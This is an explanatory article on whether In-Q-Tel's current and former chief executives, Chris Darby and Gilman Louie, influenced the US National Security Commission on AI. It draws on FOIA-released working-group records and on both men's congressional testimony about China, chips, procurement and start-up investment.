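# In-Q-Tel figures on the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

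## The commission, In-Q-Tel and the two commissioners

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary advisory body that the US Congress created in 2018 to study what artificial intelligence meant for national security. It had fifteen members, drawn mostly from technology companies, research institutions and former government posts, and it delivered its final report in March 2021. One member, Chris Darby, was chief executive of In-Q-Tel (IQT) throughout the commission's life, and another, Gilman Louie, had been its first chief executive, from 1999 to 2006. IQT is a small non-profit that invests in young technology companies on behalf of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and other US security agencies.

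Membership alone does not show whether or how the two commissioners' background influenced what the commission told Congress about competition with China and the government's own use of AI. Thirteen other people sat on the commission, some with long experience of the same agencies, and any of them could have proposed a recommendation that suits In-Q-Tel's way of working.

### The commission

Congress set up the commission in section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, part of the yearly legislation on US military policy. The trade news service Inside Defense said the commission would review how advances in AI, machine learning and related technologies could affect national security. The review covered developments abroad, ways for the United States to stay competitive, and the risks of using such systems in battle. At the time, officials increasingly feared that China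 would overtake the United States in AI. The commission could only make recommendations, but the Pentagon was receptive. Its chief information officer, Dana Deasy, told a House subcommittee in December 2018 that the new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which coordinated AI work across the armed services, would help put the commission's recommendations into practice.

Under the law, the Defense Department picked two members, the Commerce Department picked one, and leaders in Congress picked the other twelve. NSCAI's published list of members and their sponsors and Inside Defense's account together show that the chair and the senior minority member of each of six committees chose one person apiece. Republicans still controlled both chambers when the choices were due in November 2018.

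| Committee | Republican chair's choice | Senior Democrat's choice |
|---|---|---|
| House Armed Services | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | Eric Horvitz, Microsoft |
| Senate Armed Services | Katharina McFarland, former Pentagon acquisition chief | Robert Work, former deputy secretary of defense |
| House Intelligence | Safra Catz, Oracle | Steve Chien, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
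| Senate Intelligence | Jason Matheny, former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm | Chris Darby, In-Q-Tel |
| House Energy and Commerce | Andy Jassy, Amazon Web Services | Mignon Clyburn, former communications regulator |
| Senate Commerce | José-Marie Griffiths, Dakota State University | Ken Ford, Institute for Human & Machine Cognition |

The Defense Department's two appointees were William Mark of the research institute SRI International and Andrew Moore, who took over Google's cloud AI division in January 2019. The Commerce Department chose Louie. Schmidt became chair and Work vice chair. Oracle and Amazon, like In-Q-Tel, had something at stake. They were fighting in court over a huge Pentagon cloud programme when their chief executives joined the commission.

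The commissioners first met on 11 March 2019 in Washington, where, Inside Defense reported, they heard from the Defense and Commerce Departments, members of Congress and US intelligence agencies. They planned full sessions through the year and more frequent meetings of working groups, each made up of a few commissioners studying one subject. The commission issued an interim report in November 2019. Congress later moved the commission's end date from October 2020 to March 2021, and on 1 March 2021 the commissioners voted unanimously for the final report. Because the vote was unanimous, it is little help in distinguishing what Darby or Louie wanted from what the other thirteen commissioners would have accepted anyway.

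### How In-Q-Tel works

The CIA founded In-Q-Tel in 1999 to get access to Silicon Valley technology that the government was missing. *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025) credits Sue Gordon, then a CIA officer, as the driving force. Gordon thought the system suited the big defence contractors and left start-ups with no way in. In-Q-Tel is an independent non-profit company that runs a venture fund but contracts only with the federal government. It receives about $100 million a year in public money to invest, in addition to its roughly $1 billion in assets. The total it has invested is secret, but Fortune, which published German's article, used tax filings to estimate that it was at least $1.8 billion over about 25 years.

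In-Q-Tel's work starts with the agencies' needs. Steve Bowsher, who succeeded Darby as chief executive in 2023, discussed this about a year into the job in *Frontline Innovations*, a public discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that every agency that works with In-Q-Tel gives it an annual "problem set", a list of what the agency wants solved. The firm also seems used to telling the government what it should want. Bowsher recalled that several years earlier, In-Q-Tel had noticed that biotechnology was missing from the lists and asked why. The agencies agreed it was important but thought it was somebody else's job. In-Q-Tel opened a biology practice anyway.

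Junior staff then search newspapers, blogs and newsletters for promising companies and cold-call them, a routine Bowsher introduced soon after joining in 2006. German says the firm now looks into around 1,000 companies a year. It writes up what it learns and briefs the agencies even on companies it never funds. The firm's technical staff examine the companies that get further. One chief executive told an Air Force researcher in 2004 that a group of PhDs had sat in his office for two or three months, asking questions no commercial customer had ever asked.

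In-Q-Tel invests early, sometimes when a company consists of two people and a set of slides and is up to two years from shipping a product. About half the money goes into hardware. More than 80 per cent of the companies are building for commercial buyers as well as the government, and In-Q-Tel estimates that private investors put in around $40 for each dollar it invests. It tracks "pilots and adoptions", meaning trials of a product inside an agency and later decisions to use it permanently, and does not try to maximise its financial return.

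The last step is getting the product into an agency, and Bowsher acknowledged that few offices are suited to it. Most of the Defense Department and much of the intelligence community want something they can buy now and scale up quickly. In-Q-Tel looks for the exceptions, more often in the intelligence agencies, that will test an unfinished product, tolerate its faults and ask for changes. It aims to win the company a first government customer. When the wider military wants the product, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, usually takes over. Bowsher said more than twenty-five companies had made this transition.

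The mapping company Keyhole went through most of these steps unusually quickly. In-Q-Tel invested in it in 2003, while Louie was chief executive. Keyhole wanted to build a tool for the Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency, and within weeks the agency was using its technology to support US troops in Iraq. Google later acquired Keyhole and released a commercial version as Google Earth in 2005. German notes that the "within weeks" claim is In-Q-Tel's own. The firm has good reason to tell this story, particularly because it keeps some of its other investments secret.

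In-Q-Tel also places an observer on the board of each company it backs. Bowsher said these observers can see when a Chinese or Russian investor is about to make an offer, explain to the company why it should refuse, and direct it to American investors. He was speaking after the commission had closed, so this is weak evidence of what Darby was doing in 2019, but it shows that In-Q-Tel's ordinary business is closely related to both subjects at issue, China and government adoption.

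The closeness can also look like a vested interest. German reports that the press has singled out the firm's exemption from normal procurement rules, ties between a few of its board members and companies it funded, and a chief executive's salary of $2 million. None of this bears directly on the commission, but In-Q-Tel relies on public money and exists to get start-ups' products into government, so it stands to gain if Congress hears that the government should buy more of them.

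### In-Q-Tel in 2026

According to Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026), Bowsher is moving In-Q-Tel towards fewer, larger investments in fields such as autonomy, contested logistics (keeping forces supplied under attack) and critical infrastructure. Around a dozen people left or lost their jobs in the change, and about 180 remain.

In-Q-Tel's tie to the CIA came into dispute in March 2026, when Politico reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wanted her office, which oversees the intelligence agencies, to manage the firm. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026), relaying the Politico story, described pushback from the CIA and others, who warned that the move could disrupt In-Q-Tel's independence. The move could also have given Gabbard's office a better view of new technology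 across the agencies and more say over it.

Gabbard left before she could carry out the idea. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as director of national intelligence* (2026) reports that she resigned in May, and by August Jay Clayton held the post. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the bill section by section. Several sections would change the director's office, but none would move In-Q-Tel. The bill also has a classified annex, so this does not prove that the idea has been dropped.

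Meanwhile the firm's military work has grown. In October 2026 the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced an agreement with the CIA and In-Q-Tel. *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026), a news item that restates the department's release, gives the terms. In-Q-Tel will find and vet technology in six fields, including applied AI, and the department will find offices willing to take the results. Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary in charge, set a twelve-month target for moving prototypes from the lab to field trials with combatant commands. The CIA's place in the agreement suggests that it still controls the relationship, at least for now.

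### Darby and Louie

Darby came to In-Q-Tel from the technology business. He began at Bell Northern Research and Northern Telecom, held executive posts at Digital Equipment Corporation, and then ran a series of smaller companies, including the internet security consultancy @stake. Intel bought the last of them, Sarvega, in August 2005 and made him a vice president. In-Q-Tel (2006) announced his appointment, effective 18 September, and said he had advised on the creation of the Department of Homeland Security and testified to Congress on the security of critical infrastructure.

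Darby then spent most of his time at In-Q-Tel on the government side of the business. Bowsher told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that for sixteen years he had run the investing from Menlo Park, California, while Darby led the Washington office and managed relations with the agencies. On this account, Darby's main expertise was in what agencies asked for and what happened when a start-up tried to supply it.

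Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, first named a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, to the commission. The Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve, so Warner withdrew the nomination and chose Darby.

Warner's reasons are not on record, but In-Q-Tel's press release on Darby's departure, *IQT Announces CEO Transition* (2023), quotes him calling Darby "a trusted voice" in the private sector and at the highest levels of government. Richard Burr, the Republican who had chaired the same committee when the commission formed, called Darby a good friend and a trusted source of information. Such praise is common when a colleague leaves, and both men were speaking more than two years after the final report. The tributes show that the two senators who led the committee listened to Darby, which would have been true whether or not he sat on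 a commission. Darby handed over to Bowsher on 8 September 2023 and retired that December.

Louie made his name in video games. He founded and ran the publicly traded company Spectrum HoloByte and was later chief creative officer of Hasbro Interactive. *Appendix F* of the commission's final report, which gives the official biographies, says he led In-Q-Tel from 1999 until 2006, when he co-founded Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm that invests in early-stage technology companies. He also served on a technical advisory group to the Senate Intelligence Committee and on an earlier national commission that reviewed the intelligence community's research programmes, and his board seats included the satellite company Maxar Technologies. When he joined the commission, Inside Defense also listed him on technical advisory boards at Google and Lockheed Martin. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross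 nominated him.

Darby and Louie had different ties to In-Q-Tel while they served on the commission. Darby was running In-Q-Tel and sat on its board of trustees, and its budget came from the agencies whose use of AI the commission was examining. Louie had left thirteen years before the commission's first meeting. Whatever he kept from In-Q-Tel had mixed with more than a decade of private investing, and his interests by then lay with his own firm and the companies on whose boards he sat. If his arguments resemble In-Q-Tel's, they may simply reflect his experience as a venture capitalist.

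Neither seat was reserved for In-Q-Tel. Warner filled one, after first offering it to a politician, and the Commerce Secretary filled the other. Other commissioners also knew the agencies well. Matheny had recently come from running intelligence research, and McFarland from Pentagon purchasing. But of the fifteen biographies in the final report, only those of the two In-Q-Tel men describe running a venture fund, and both had run In-Q-Tel on the government's behalf.

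## What the commission's internal records show

The commission did most of its early work in small groups that met in private. Darby and Louie were both assigned to a three-person group on international competitiveness, chaired by Jason Matheny. In 2019 this group studied China, US allies and the legal controls on selling technology abroad. Neither man was in the group that dealt with how the government should buy and use AI.

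### How the records became public

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group in Washington, obtained these records through a lawsuit. According to EPIC's history of the case, it asked the commission on 11 September 2019 for its papers and for access to its meetings, and sued on 27 September. Judge Trevor McFadden refused to issue an immediate order in October, but on 3 December he ruled that the commission was an "agency" and had to comply with the Freedom of Information Act. The first 105 pages arrived in January 2020, and further batches followed roughly monthly until February 2021.

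On 1 June 2020 McFadden ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to open their meetings, also applied to the commission. The commission held its first public meeting that July. By then it had held five full meetings in private and sent Congress an interim report, so anyone studying its formative period has to rely on the released papers.

The commission's internal records have large gaps. Agencies may withhold material that would expose their internal deliberations, and the commission used this exemption heavily. It withheld all eight pages of minutes from its first full meeting, arguing in NSCAI's *Vaughn Index*, a list justifying each deletion, that releasing them would "chill open and frank discussions". It also withheld a 33-page spreadsheet of staff contacts with outsiders. NSCAI (2020) told EPIC that by August 2020 it had finished processing the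 unclassified papers that went to the full commission, except for some that other agencies were still reviewing. Most of the gaps in those papers were therefore deliberate rather than the result of a backlog.

### The competitiveness group

Yll Bajraktari (2019), the commission's executive director, listed the working groups in a status email to the commissioners on 24 April 2019.

| Working group, April 2019 | Members |
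|---|---|
| 1. AI research | Moore, Schmidt, Horvitz |
| 2. National security applications | Catz, Ford, McFarland, Jassy, Chien |
| 3. Public-private partnerships | Clyburn, Jassy, Chien |
| 4. Preparing citizens for AI | Griffiths, Work, Mark, Clyburn |
| 5. International competitiveness | Matheny, Darby, Louie |

All fifteen commissioners sat on at least one of the five groups, and three of them sat on two. In-Q-Tel's current and former chief executives made up two thirds of the competitiveness group and did not sit on the other four.

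The partnerships group disbanded after one meeting in May, and the staff took over its subject as a "special project". The later groups were renumbered, so the competitiveness group is Group 5 in the papers of early May and Group 4 from 28 May. Bajraktari's April email called it "Ensuring International Competitiveness in AI", but by July the emails called it "International Cooperation and Competitiveness". The name change probably means little, since the title on the agenda for the group's first meeting already included both "cooperation" and "competitiveness".

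The group's task was to identify non-military steps to keep the United States from ceding an advantage in AI to its adversaries, and to find openings for US-led cooperation. The summary of its first meeting, which NSCAI (2020) released in May 2020, lists the subjects the group planned to cover. The list includes entanglement with adversaries, technical standards, immigration, and the transfer of technology abroad, but not government purchasing.

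That first meeting took place at the Pentagon on 7 May 2019. The commission released the meeting's agenda in the same file as NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in National Security AI Application* (2020), the agenda of another group. The May 2019 agenda lists Darby as chief executive of In-Q-Tel and Louie as "Founder of In-Q-Tel" and a partner in his own firm, so the people at the meeting knew of both connections. The programme was almost entirely about China. A National Security Council official was to cover China's foreign policy aims, and briefers from the National Intelligence Council, the FBI and a Pentagon office for commercial and economic analysis were to explain how China used AI to pursue them. The last briefing session was on what the US government had to change to stay competitive.

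All three members attended. The summary contains almost nothing readable about what they thought of it, because the commission blacked out the "key themes". The readable decisions are procedural. The members agreed to keep holding full-day meetings, and the staff were to write up a framework for the group to present to the full commission on 20 May.

The second meeting, on 20 June, was about allies. The agenda listed a State Department adviser on international AI principles, followed by diplomats from Japan, Britain, Australia, the European Union and, provisionally, India. The group wanted to know how these governments saw the challenge from China and how the United States could use its alliances to compete. The commission also removed the staff's impressions and takeaways from this summary before releasing it.

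The September meeting came closest to In-Q-Tel's own business. In an email of August 2019 a member of staff wrote to "Jason, Gilman, and Chris" with draft agendas, which leaves no doubt whose meeting it was. The email survives in a chain that Bajraktari forwarded, *Draft Agendas for September NSCAI Meetings* (2019). The group's regular meeting on 16 September would deal mostly with "control regimes", of which the email named three:

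- Export controls, the legal limits on selling or transferring sensitive technology abroad.
- Foreign investment screening by the committee known as CFIUS, whose powers Congress had widened in a 2018 law, FIRRMA.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty countries coordinate their export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses.

The staff had also arranged a discussion of long-term competitive strategy with Stephen Rosen, a Harvard political scientist, and Mike Vickers, a former Pentagon intelligence chief.

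Darby and Louie would both have had practical things to say about investment screening. Bowsher has described how In-Q-Tel's board observers steer companies away from Chinese and Russian money, and Louie's firm worked in the same market. But the staff drew up this agenda, and the three regimes were an obvious choice for any group studying competition with China a year after Congress had rewritten the investment law. The email shows which subjects the staff put in front of the two men. It is much weaker evidence that either man asked for them.

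The same email mentions a second September meeting, held jointly with the special project on public-private partnerships. A status email of 3 September, in the file that opens with NSCAI's *US vs China in AI Research* (2020), gives the date as 17 September, to be confirmed. The joint meeting suggests that the groups' work was not entirely separate. The partnerships project examined how the Defense Department and technology companies could work together, a question closely related to adoption, and Darby and Louie were at least invited to discuss it. The commission blacked out the meeting's topic.

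In-Q-Tel also had contact with the commission that did not go through Darby or Louie. On 7 May, while both men were at the Pentagon, the partnerships group met in Santa Clara, California. Its agenda lists In-Q-Tel's Bowsher on a panel about expanding the Pentagon's cooperation with Silicon Valley on AI, alongside executives from the chip designer Nvidia and the software company C3. In June, Bajraktari named In-Q-Tel among eighteen organisations that the staff had recently been in touch with. Any In-Q-Tel ideas in the commission's work could have come from these conversations. The withheld spreadsheet might have helped show whether they did.

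### The groups they were not in

Alarm about China extended beyond the competitiveness group. NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research* (2019) summarises a meeting of Moore, Schmidt and Horvitz on 28 June 2019. The three agreed that the US lead in AI research was at risk sooner than people appreciated, and that rapid Chinese progress and tight federal funding for basic research were eroding it further. Two of them had come from Google and one from Microsoft, so the commission's concern about China did not depend on its In-Q-Tel members.

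The applications group, which covered the government's own use of AI, is the more important comparison. The summary of its 9 September 2019 meeting is complete except for the name of a commissioner's assistant, which was removed (NSCAI, 2020). Catz chaired, McFarland and Chien attended, and Jassy joined by secure video. They concluded that the government had set the right direction on AI but was moving too slowly, and that the armed forces and intelligence agencies needed to adopt AI "at scale" to keep their military advantage. They also concluded that small programmes were succeeding without changing the organisations around them, and that senior leaders would have to force the change and find money for it in the budget.

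The group wanted "a completely different approach" to purchasing. The Pentagon had designed its system for physical equipment, with long development schedules and sequential testing, but AI needed to be bought, tested and fielded quickly in repeated cycles. The group thought a "peacetime mentality" and fear of risk stood in the way. It also proposed a minimum standard for adoption. An AI system should be able to decide or respond faster than a person and just as accurately, with adequate assurance that it was reliable and safe. Agencies should be more willing to risk using systems that met this standard.

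Neither Darby nor Louie was a member, though much of this could have come from In-Q-Tel. The meeting's agenda, which NSCAI (2020) released in June 2020, has a session with Robert Work on an earlier Pentagon technology strategy. The other speakers were all from government, most of them senior officers and officials from the armed services, and the agenda lists no investors or start-ups. Afterwards the staff were to work on the main recommendations about purchasing with McFarland, who had once run Pentagon acquisition. Crediting Darby or Louie with a proposal would require a similar record naming one of them.

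It does not rule the two men out. They could have spoken up when the groups reported to the full commission, and the applications group's summary covers only one day of a process that continued for another eighteen months.

### Lines of effort

After 2019 the commission organised its work by "lines of effort". The interim report had five, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk: research, national security applications, talent, protecting and building on technological advantages, and global cooperation. The last two included much of what Matheny, Darby and Louie had been studying.

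Louie's later assignments appear in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the published record of a hearing on 12 March 2021. Representative James Langevin introduced him there as a commissioner on three lines of effort: protecting and building on AI advantages, marshalling global cooperation, and threat analysis and response actions. Louie had thus stayed with the subjects of the 2019 group and added one. Langevin did not say that Louie led any of the three.

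There is no equally clear statement about Darby. The best evidence is a December 2020 podcast interview, Eye on AI's *Biodata as an instrument of National Power* (2020). The host, Craig Smith, also worked for the commission as a special government employee and was interviewing commissioners about its latest recommendations. He repeatedly referred to "your line of effort" when asking Darby about biotechnology and computer chips, but never named it. Those subjects best fit the line of effort on protecting and building on technological advantages, which was also one of Louie's. Metacast's *Episode 41* (2020) records that Louie appeared on Eye on AI in June 2020 to discuss his own line of effort's proposals on AI hardware and 5G. The two were therefore probably still working together, but this is an inference from the topics.

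Someone who spoke for a line of effort did not necessarily write its proposals. Darby said he was no expert on quantum computing, which Smith also raised, and that he had been listening to people who knew much more.

### Who wrote the papers

Through 2019 the staff did much of the drafting. They prepared the agendas and wrote a research memo for each group to discuss. In July, Schmidt asked for a working document setting out what the commissioners currently believed to be true. The staff produced a list of "framework beliefs" and asked all fifteen commissioners for comments by 1 September. Jassy sent his comments a day late, and his covering email is among the released papers.

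Comments of that kind from Darby or Louie would be more useful than any list of members, but EPIC stopped looking for them. In October 2020 it agreed to limit its request to the emails of five other commissioners, whom NSCAI (2020) listed in a letter: Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore. The commission released four more batches under the narrower request from November 2020 to February 2021.

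In its narrowed request, EPIC also asked for all records on the drafting of the interim report's section on global AI cooperation, the competitiveness group's subject. EPIC's list of the batches that followed includes emails from the five commissioners and a few administrative papers, but no drafts of that section.

### Conflicts of interest

EPIC's choice of names reflects its suspicion of the technology industry. All five people had come from Google, Oracle, Microsoft or Amazon, which had an obvious interest in how much AI the government bought and how strictly it regulated the technology. EPIC complained that the commission worked in secret and later that its final report proposed no binding limits on the use of AI.

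In-Q-Tel and Louie's firm, Alsop Louie Partners, drew much less attention. EPIC requested every member's financial and ethics disclosures, which would have included those of both men. But in describing what it received, EPIC mentions only Schmidt's 38-page form. Its history of the case doesn't mention the investments of In-Q-Tel or Alsop Louie.

Robert Work, the vice chair, answered concerns about industry's role by saying that members declared their companies' interests and that the commission sought consensus. A declaration lets colleagues discount what a member says, but the member still takes part in the discussion. Consensus makes it hard for one commissioner to win a favour for one company, but it offers less protection when a proposal would suit many members at once, as a call for the government to buy more commercial technology would have done.

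In the December 2020 podcast, Darby suggested that Congress could support quantum computing with tax credits, loan guarantees and "thoughtful" equity financing for particular start-ups. Smith then asked whether D-Wave, a maker of early quantum computers, received government money. Darby said it did in the sense that In-Q-Tel was an investor, and pointed out that there were other companies in the field. He was open about the stake, but it came up after he had made the case for public support.

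## What Darby and Louie argued in public

Darby and Louie each testified to the House of Representatives while the commission existed. Darby appeared before a subcommittee of the Intelligence Committee on 12 February 2020. He was the only commissioner at that hearing, and he said that he was speaking for himself and not for In-Q-Tel, the intelligence community or the commission. Louie appeared with Schmidt, Work and Clyburn at the joint hearing of 12 March 2021 to present the commission's findings, eleven days after it approved its final report. Darby's testimony is therefore the better guide to personal views, although he had been a commissioner for about a year and could have picked up some of his from the commission.

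### Darby's case for public investment

Darby's written testimony, *The Unseen Conflict* (2020), starts from the idea that countries now gain power through commercial technology as much as through weapons. He thought China understood this and was building in layers. A country that buys a Chinese 5G network may find it easy to add Chinese mobile payments, and then Chinese surveillance services. In the hearing transcript, the House Intelligence Committee's *Emerging Technologies and National Security* (2020), he gives the example of Ecuador, which had imported a Chinese surveillance system. If American companies had no place in such networks, he said, the United States would have no say in the norms that came with them.

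He argued that American investors were not filling the gap because venture capital is a "pattern recognition business". Investors look for companies like the ones that made them money before, which in 2020 mostly meant software sold by subscription. Projects still in a university or laboratory are too early for them. "Hard tech" companies, such as chip makers, may be further along but still have no revenue, and they need too much capital at too much risk.

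Darby said Chinese investors were willing to make investments that Americans would not, because they were also serving China's long-term security and economic interests. They were already funding start-ups formed at American universities, which drew on $37 billion a year of federal research money. A Chinese investor could thus end up with a stake in the results of research that US taxpayers had funded. Darby concluded that the government had an opportunity, and even an obligation, to invest where private American investors did not. Public money supports research, but little funding is available for the long stretch between research and a commercially viable product, which he called the "commercialization gap".

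His main example was chips. Venture capital had long funded the American semiconductor industry, but the funding waned when returns fell below those in other sectors. Meanwhile, the mature part of the industry moved to China and other parts of Asia. Most new American chip companies were "fabless", meaning they designed chips but had no factory, so they had to use TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea for the most advanced manufacturing. The investors had all acted reasonably, but the country had come to depend on foreign factories for parts that its weapons and intelligence systems needed.

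Darby had heard some of this from companies In-Q-Tel had invested in. He told the subcommittee that the chip companies among them lacked tools, access to a domestic factory, and facilities for packaging, the step that encloses and connects a finished chip. He had also had a career in hardware, and he named two of his former employers, Digital Equipment Corporation and Nortel, to show that technology giants can fall.

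He asked Congress for three things:

- A national technology strategy, with a plan for carrying it out, written jointly by government and the private sector.
- A matching investment plan. It would coordinate research spending with allies, develop technical talent, and put public money "at scale" into commercialization where American investors were absent or needed encouragement.
- Immediate spending on "enabling infrastructure", such as chip factories and packaging plants that start-ups could use, and data sets for genetics and machine learning.

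He did not say what all this would cost.

In-Q-Tel had a stake in some of what he recommended, as it did in D-Wave, which he discussed on a podcast ten months later. In his written testimony, he presented Parallel Wireless, a maker of 5G equipment, as proof that the United States could compete with China's Huawei, but didn't mention that In-Q-Tel had invested in the company. He disclosed the investment at the hearing when a member asked about 5G. He also praised a bill that would set aside $750 million for research into American 5G alternatives. One of its sponsors was Mark Warner, who had put him on the commission.

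### Can the government choose well?

Jim Himes, the subcommittee's chairman, said Americans find it "culturally odd" for their government to invest in some companies and subsidise others. He asked how the government could do what Darby wanted in a country with no industrial policy.

Darby answered by describing how In-Q-Tel looks for companies that will matter to national security years later. About twelve years earlier, he said, a colleague had taken him to see Twitter when it was three men in a small San Francisco office, and he had thought it a waste of time. The colleague told him that the agencies would care about social media in seven or eight years, and that In-Q-Tel should back companies that could analyse it instead of backing Twitter itself. Himes then cut him off because time had run out.

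In-Q-Tel's record gives this answer some support. Darby said it had about 500 portfolio companies, that 78 per cent had successfully piloted their technology for the intelligence community, and that the agencies had adopted 57 per cent of those. But these figures measure whether a product was useful to an agency, so they are poor evidence that the government could choose a chip factory. In-Q-Tel also usually invests beside private funds, which helps it choose. Global Venturing's *The rest of the 100* quotes a tax filing in which In-Q-Tel put private venture investment at over $10 for each of its own dollars. Darby said those private investors have stayed away from hard tech, so the government would be choosing without their judgement.

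His best reply was that public money would "syndicate" private money, meaning it would attract other investors. The argument is most convincing for shared infrastructure. A factory open to every American chip designer makes all of them cheaper to fund without officials having to guess which will succeed, though officials must still decide which technology deserves a factory.

A blunter reply is that some waste is acceptable. *Time for a New National Innovation System* (2021), an article in the journal PRISM, concedes that China's system "wastes vast sums of money" but argues that Xi Jinping does not judge it by its efficiency. He wants China to lead in virtually all advanced technologies. That goal explains why losses have not deterred China, but it doesn't give American officials a rule for when to stop funding a failing project, and Darby did not suggest one.

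Darby rejected one kind of state investment. Attorney General William Barr had raised the idea of buying shares in Nokia or Ericsson to counter Huawei. When Representative André Carson asked whether this was wise, Darby said he preferred to back start-ups that could undercut Huawei on cost, and called the Chinese company "definitely beatable". DJ Patil, a former US chief data scientist, also favoured new bets over buying shares in old companies. Darby's prediction looks poor so far, as Foreign Affairs' *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* (2026) counts wireless telecommunications equipment among the technologies that China is far ahead in making and deploying. However, Darby had expected the contest to last ten years, and his optimism depended on the United States investing more.

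Many people outside In-Q-Tel could have made the same diagnosis. Nick Sinai, a former White House technology official who advised the venture firm Insight Partners, agreed at the same hearing that American venture capital neglected some sectors. The principle of spending public money where private money is missing was also familiar at the CIA. In November 2017 its head of science and technology, Dawn Meyerriecks, said that the agency wanted to invest tax dollars only in things nobody else was investing in, according to The CyberWire's *Challenges for innovators, courtesy of the Intelligence Community* (2017).

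The remedy is closer to In-Q-Tel's own practice, in which a public investor works through start-ups and tries to bring private funds along. Darby's colleagues Sarah Sewall and Steve Bowsher argued similarly in *Amid Crises, Don't Neglect the War for Technology*, criticising the country for replacing the government's old role in innovation with faith in the private sector. *The Innovation Wars* (Foreign Affairs, March/April 2021), by Sewall and Darby, then called for public funding of start-ups in priority technologies. It came out at about the same time as the commission's final report, so it shows that Darby still held the view but not that the commission got it from him.

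Darby said less about how agencies should adopt new technology. He wanted the intelligence agencies to promote younger people faster, let staff move in and out of government, and stop penalising those who took sensible risks. Darby, who had been in his own job for fourteen years, also thought officials usually changed jobs after two years, too soon to build trust with technology companies.

Sinai, an investor outside In-Q-Tel, made the more detailed case for government adoption that day. Sinai (2020) wrote in his testimony that entering the government market usually took a young company several years and millions of dollars. He told the subcommittee that the big contractors who advise agencies on new technology have a conflict of interest because they make their money building custom systems. He proposed a government unit to test commercial products and guide companies through security clearances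 and contracts. He also said that In-Q-Tel's model had limitations and that only a few of the companies he worked with had In-Q-Tel as a co-investor.

The Republican members boycotted the hearing, so only Democrats attended. Himes thanked Darby and the other witnesses in *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile*, the subcommittee's later report on innovation in the intelligence agencies. Darby could therefore reach some members of Congress without going through the commission.

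### Louie's testimony

In his opening statement in March 2021, Louie described threats that exploit an open society. He said adversaries were using AI to improve disinformation and cyberattacks, harvesting data on Americans to manipulate or coerce them, and stealing technology. He called for a round-the-clock centre to counter disinformation, better protection for government databases, and tighter export controls and foreign investment screening. He also wanted the intelligence agencies to use AI in all their work, from collection to analysis.

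Very little of this can be credited to Louie personally. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) made the same points on behalf of all four witnesses, often in the same words, including the phrase "gathering storm of foreign influence". Louie's answers to questions, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's record of the hearing, are better evidence of his own views.

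James Langevin, who chaired the hearing, asked how the Defense Department could get AI into use faster. Like the commission's applications group in 2019, Louie said the department had to stop buying software as if it were hardware. Software "never ends", so the department should buy it as a continual process. Congress had begun testing a single budget category for software, but he considered this only a start. He said the department also needed a different culture and buyers who understood what they were buying.

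Louie attributed the remark that software never ends to a source outside In-Q-Tel, the Software Acquisition and Practices (SWAP) study. The study came from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body chaired until 2020 by Schmidt, who also chaired the commission. Sinai had already urged the intelligence agencies to consider the board's software recommendations, and a Council on Foreign Relations report also found that Pentagon purchasing struggled to keep pace with software.

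Louie used In-Q-Tel as evidence only once, when Representative Mike Rogers asked whether private companies wanted to work with the Defense Department. Louie replied that many people had bet against In-Q-Tel when he was setting it up, because they could not see why a young entrepreneur would approach an intelligence agency, but that plenty of Americans turned out to want to serve. Darby had said much the same in 2020, when he told Himes that In-Q-Tel had no trouble getting into early deals.

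After the hearing, Representative Seth Moulton asked in writing what the department should build for itself. Louie answered that it should buy commercial products whenever possible and pay for government-only ones where the market had nothing suitable. He said the department should also constantly scout for new technology and publish an unclassified list of problems that companies could help solve. This closely resembles In-Q-Tel's practice of scouting for companies that fit the agencies' problem sets. In an interview for Stanford University's *VC Visionaries*, Louie explained how the firm had obscured top-secret information while working with industry. But he told Moulton that the scouting programme and the published list were steps in the commission's report, and Work had also testified that the department should give priority to commercial AI. Louie's answer shows that he supported these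 ideas, but not whether he introduced them.

Louie sounded like a working venture capitalist when he discussed foreign investment, and an investor could have learned everything he said about it without working at In-Q-Tel. Representative Hank Johnson asked him about Chinese money in American AI start-ups. Louie said that some of it was benign and some suspect, but that disclosure to CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment, was still basically voluntary. He wanted companies in critical fields to have to disclose any direct or indirect investment from China or Russia. The government had failed for years to produce a list of those fields, so start-ups were guessing. He also discussed the long and short versions of the filing form and suggested enlisting the law firms that start-ups already use.

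### Open research and theft

Louie considered foreign talent one of America's main advantages over China. He wanted to widen several existing visa categories, make it easier for entrepreneurs to come, and offer a visa to anyone who earned a doctorate in science or technology and passed screening. Schmidt also argued for keeping foreign scientists trained at American universities. Louie linked talent to open science, in which researchers publish and share their findings. He said China "does not believe in open science" and begged Congress not to give up the advantage.

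Later in the hearing he asked what the point of leading in research was if a rival could steal it. Representative Clay Higgins had just cited more than a thousand FBI investigations into Chinese theft of American technology. The objection to open science also goes beyond theft, because a rival can read what American scientists publish. Himes had similarly warned in 2020 that the most powerful AI would be almost as easy to copy or steal as any other software.

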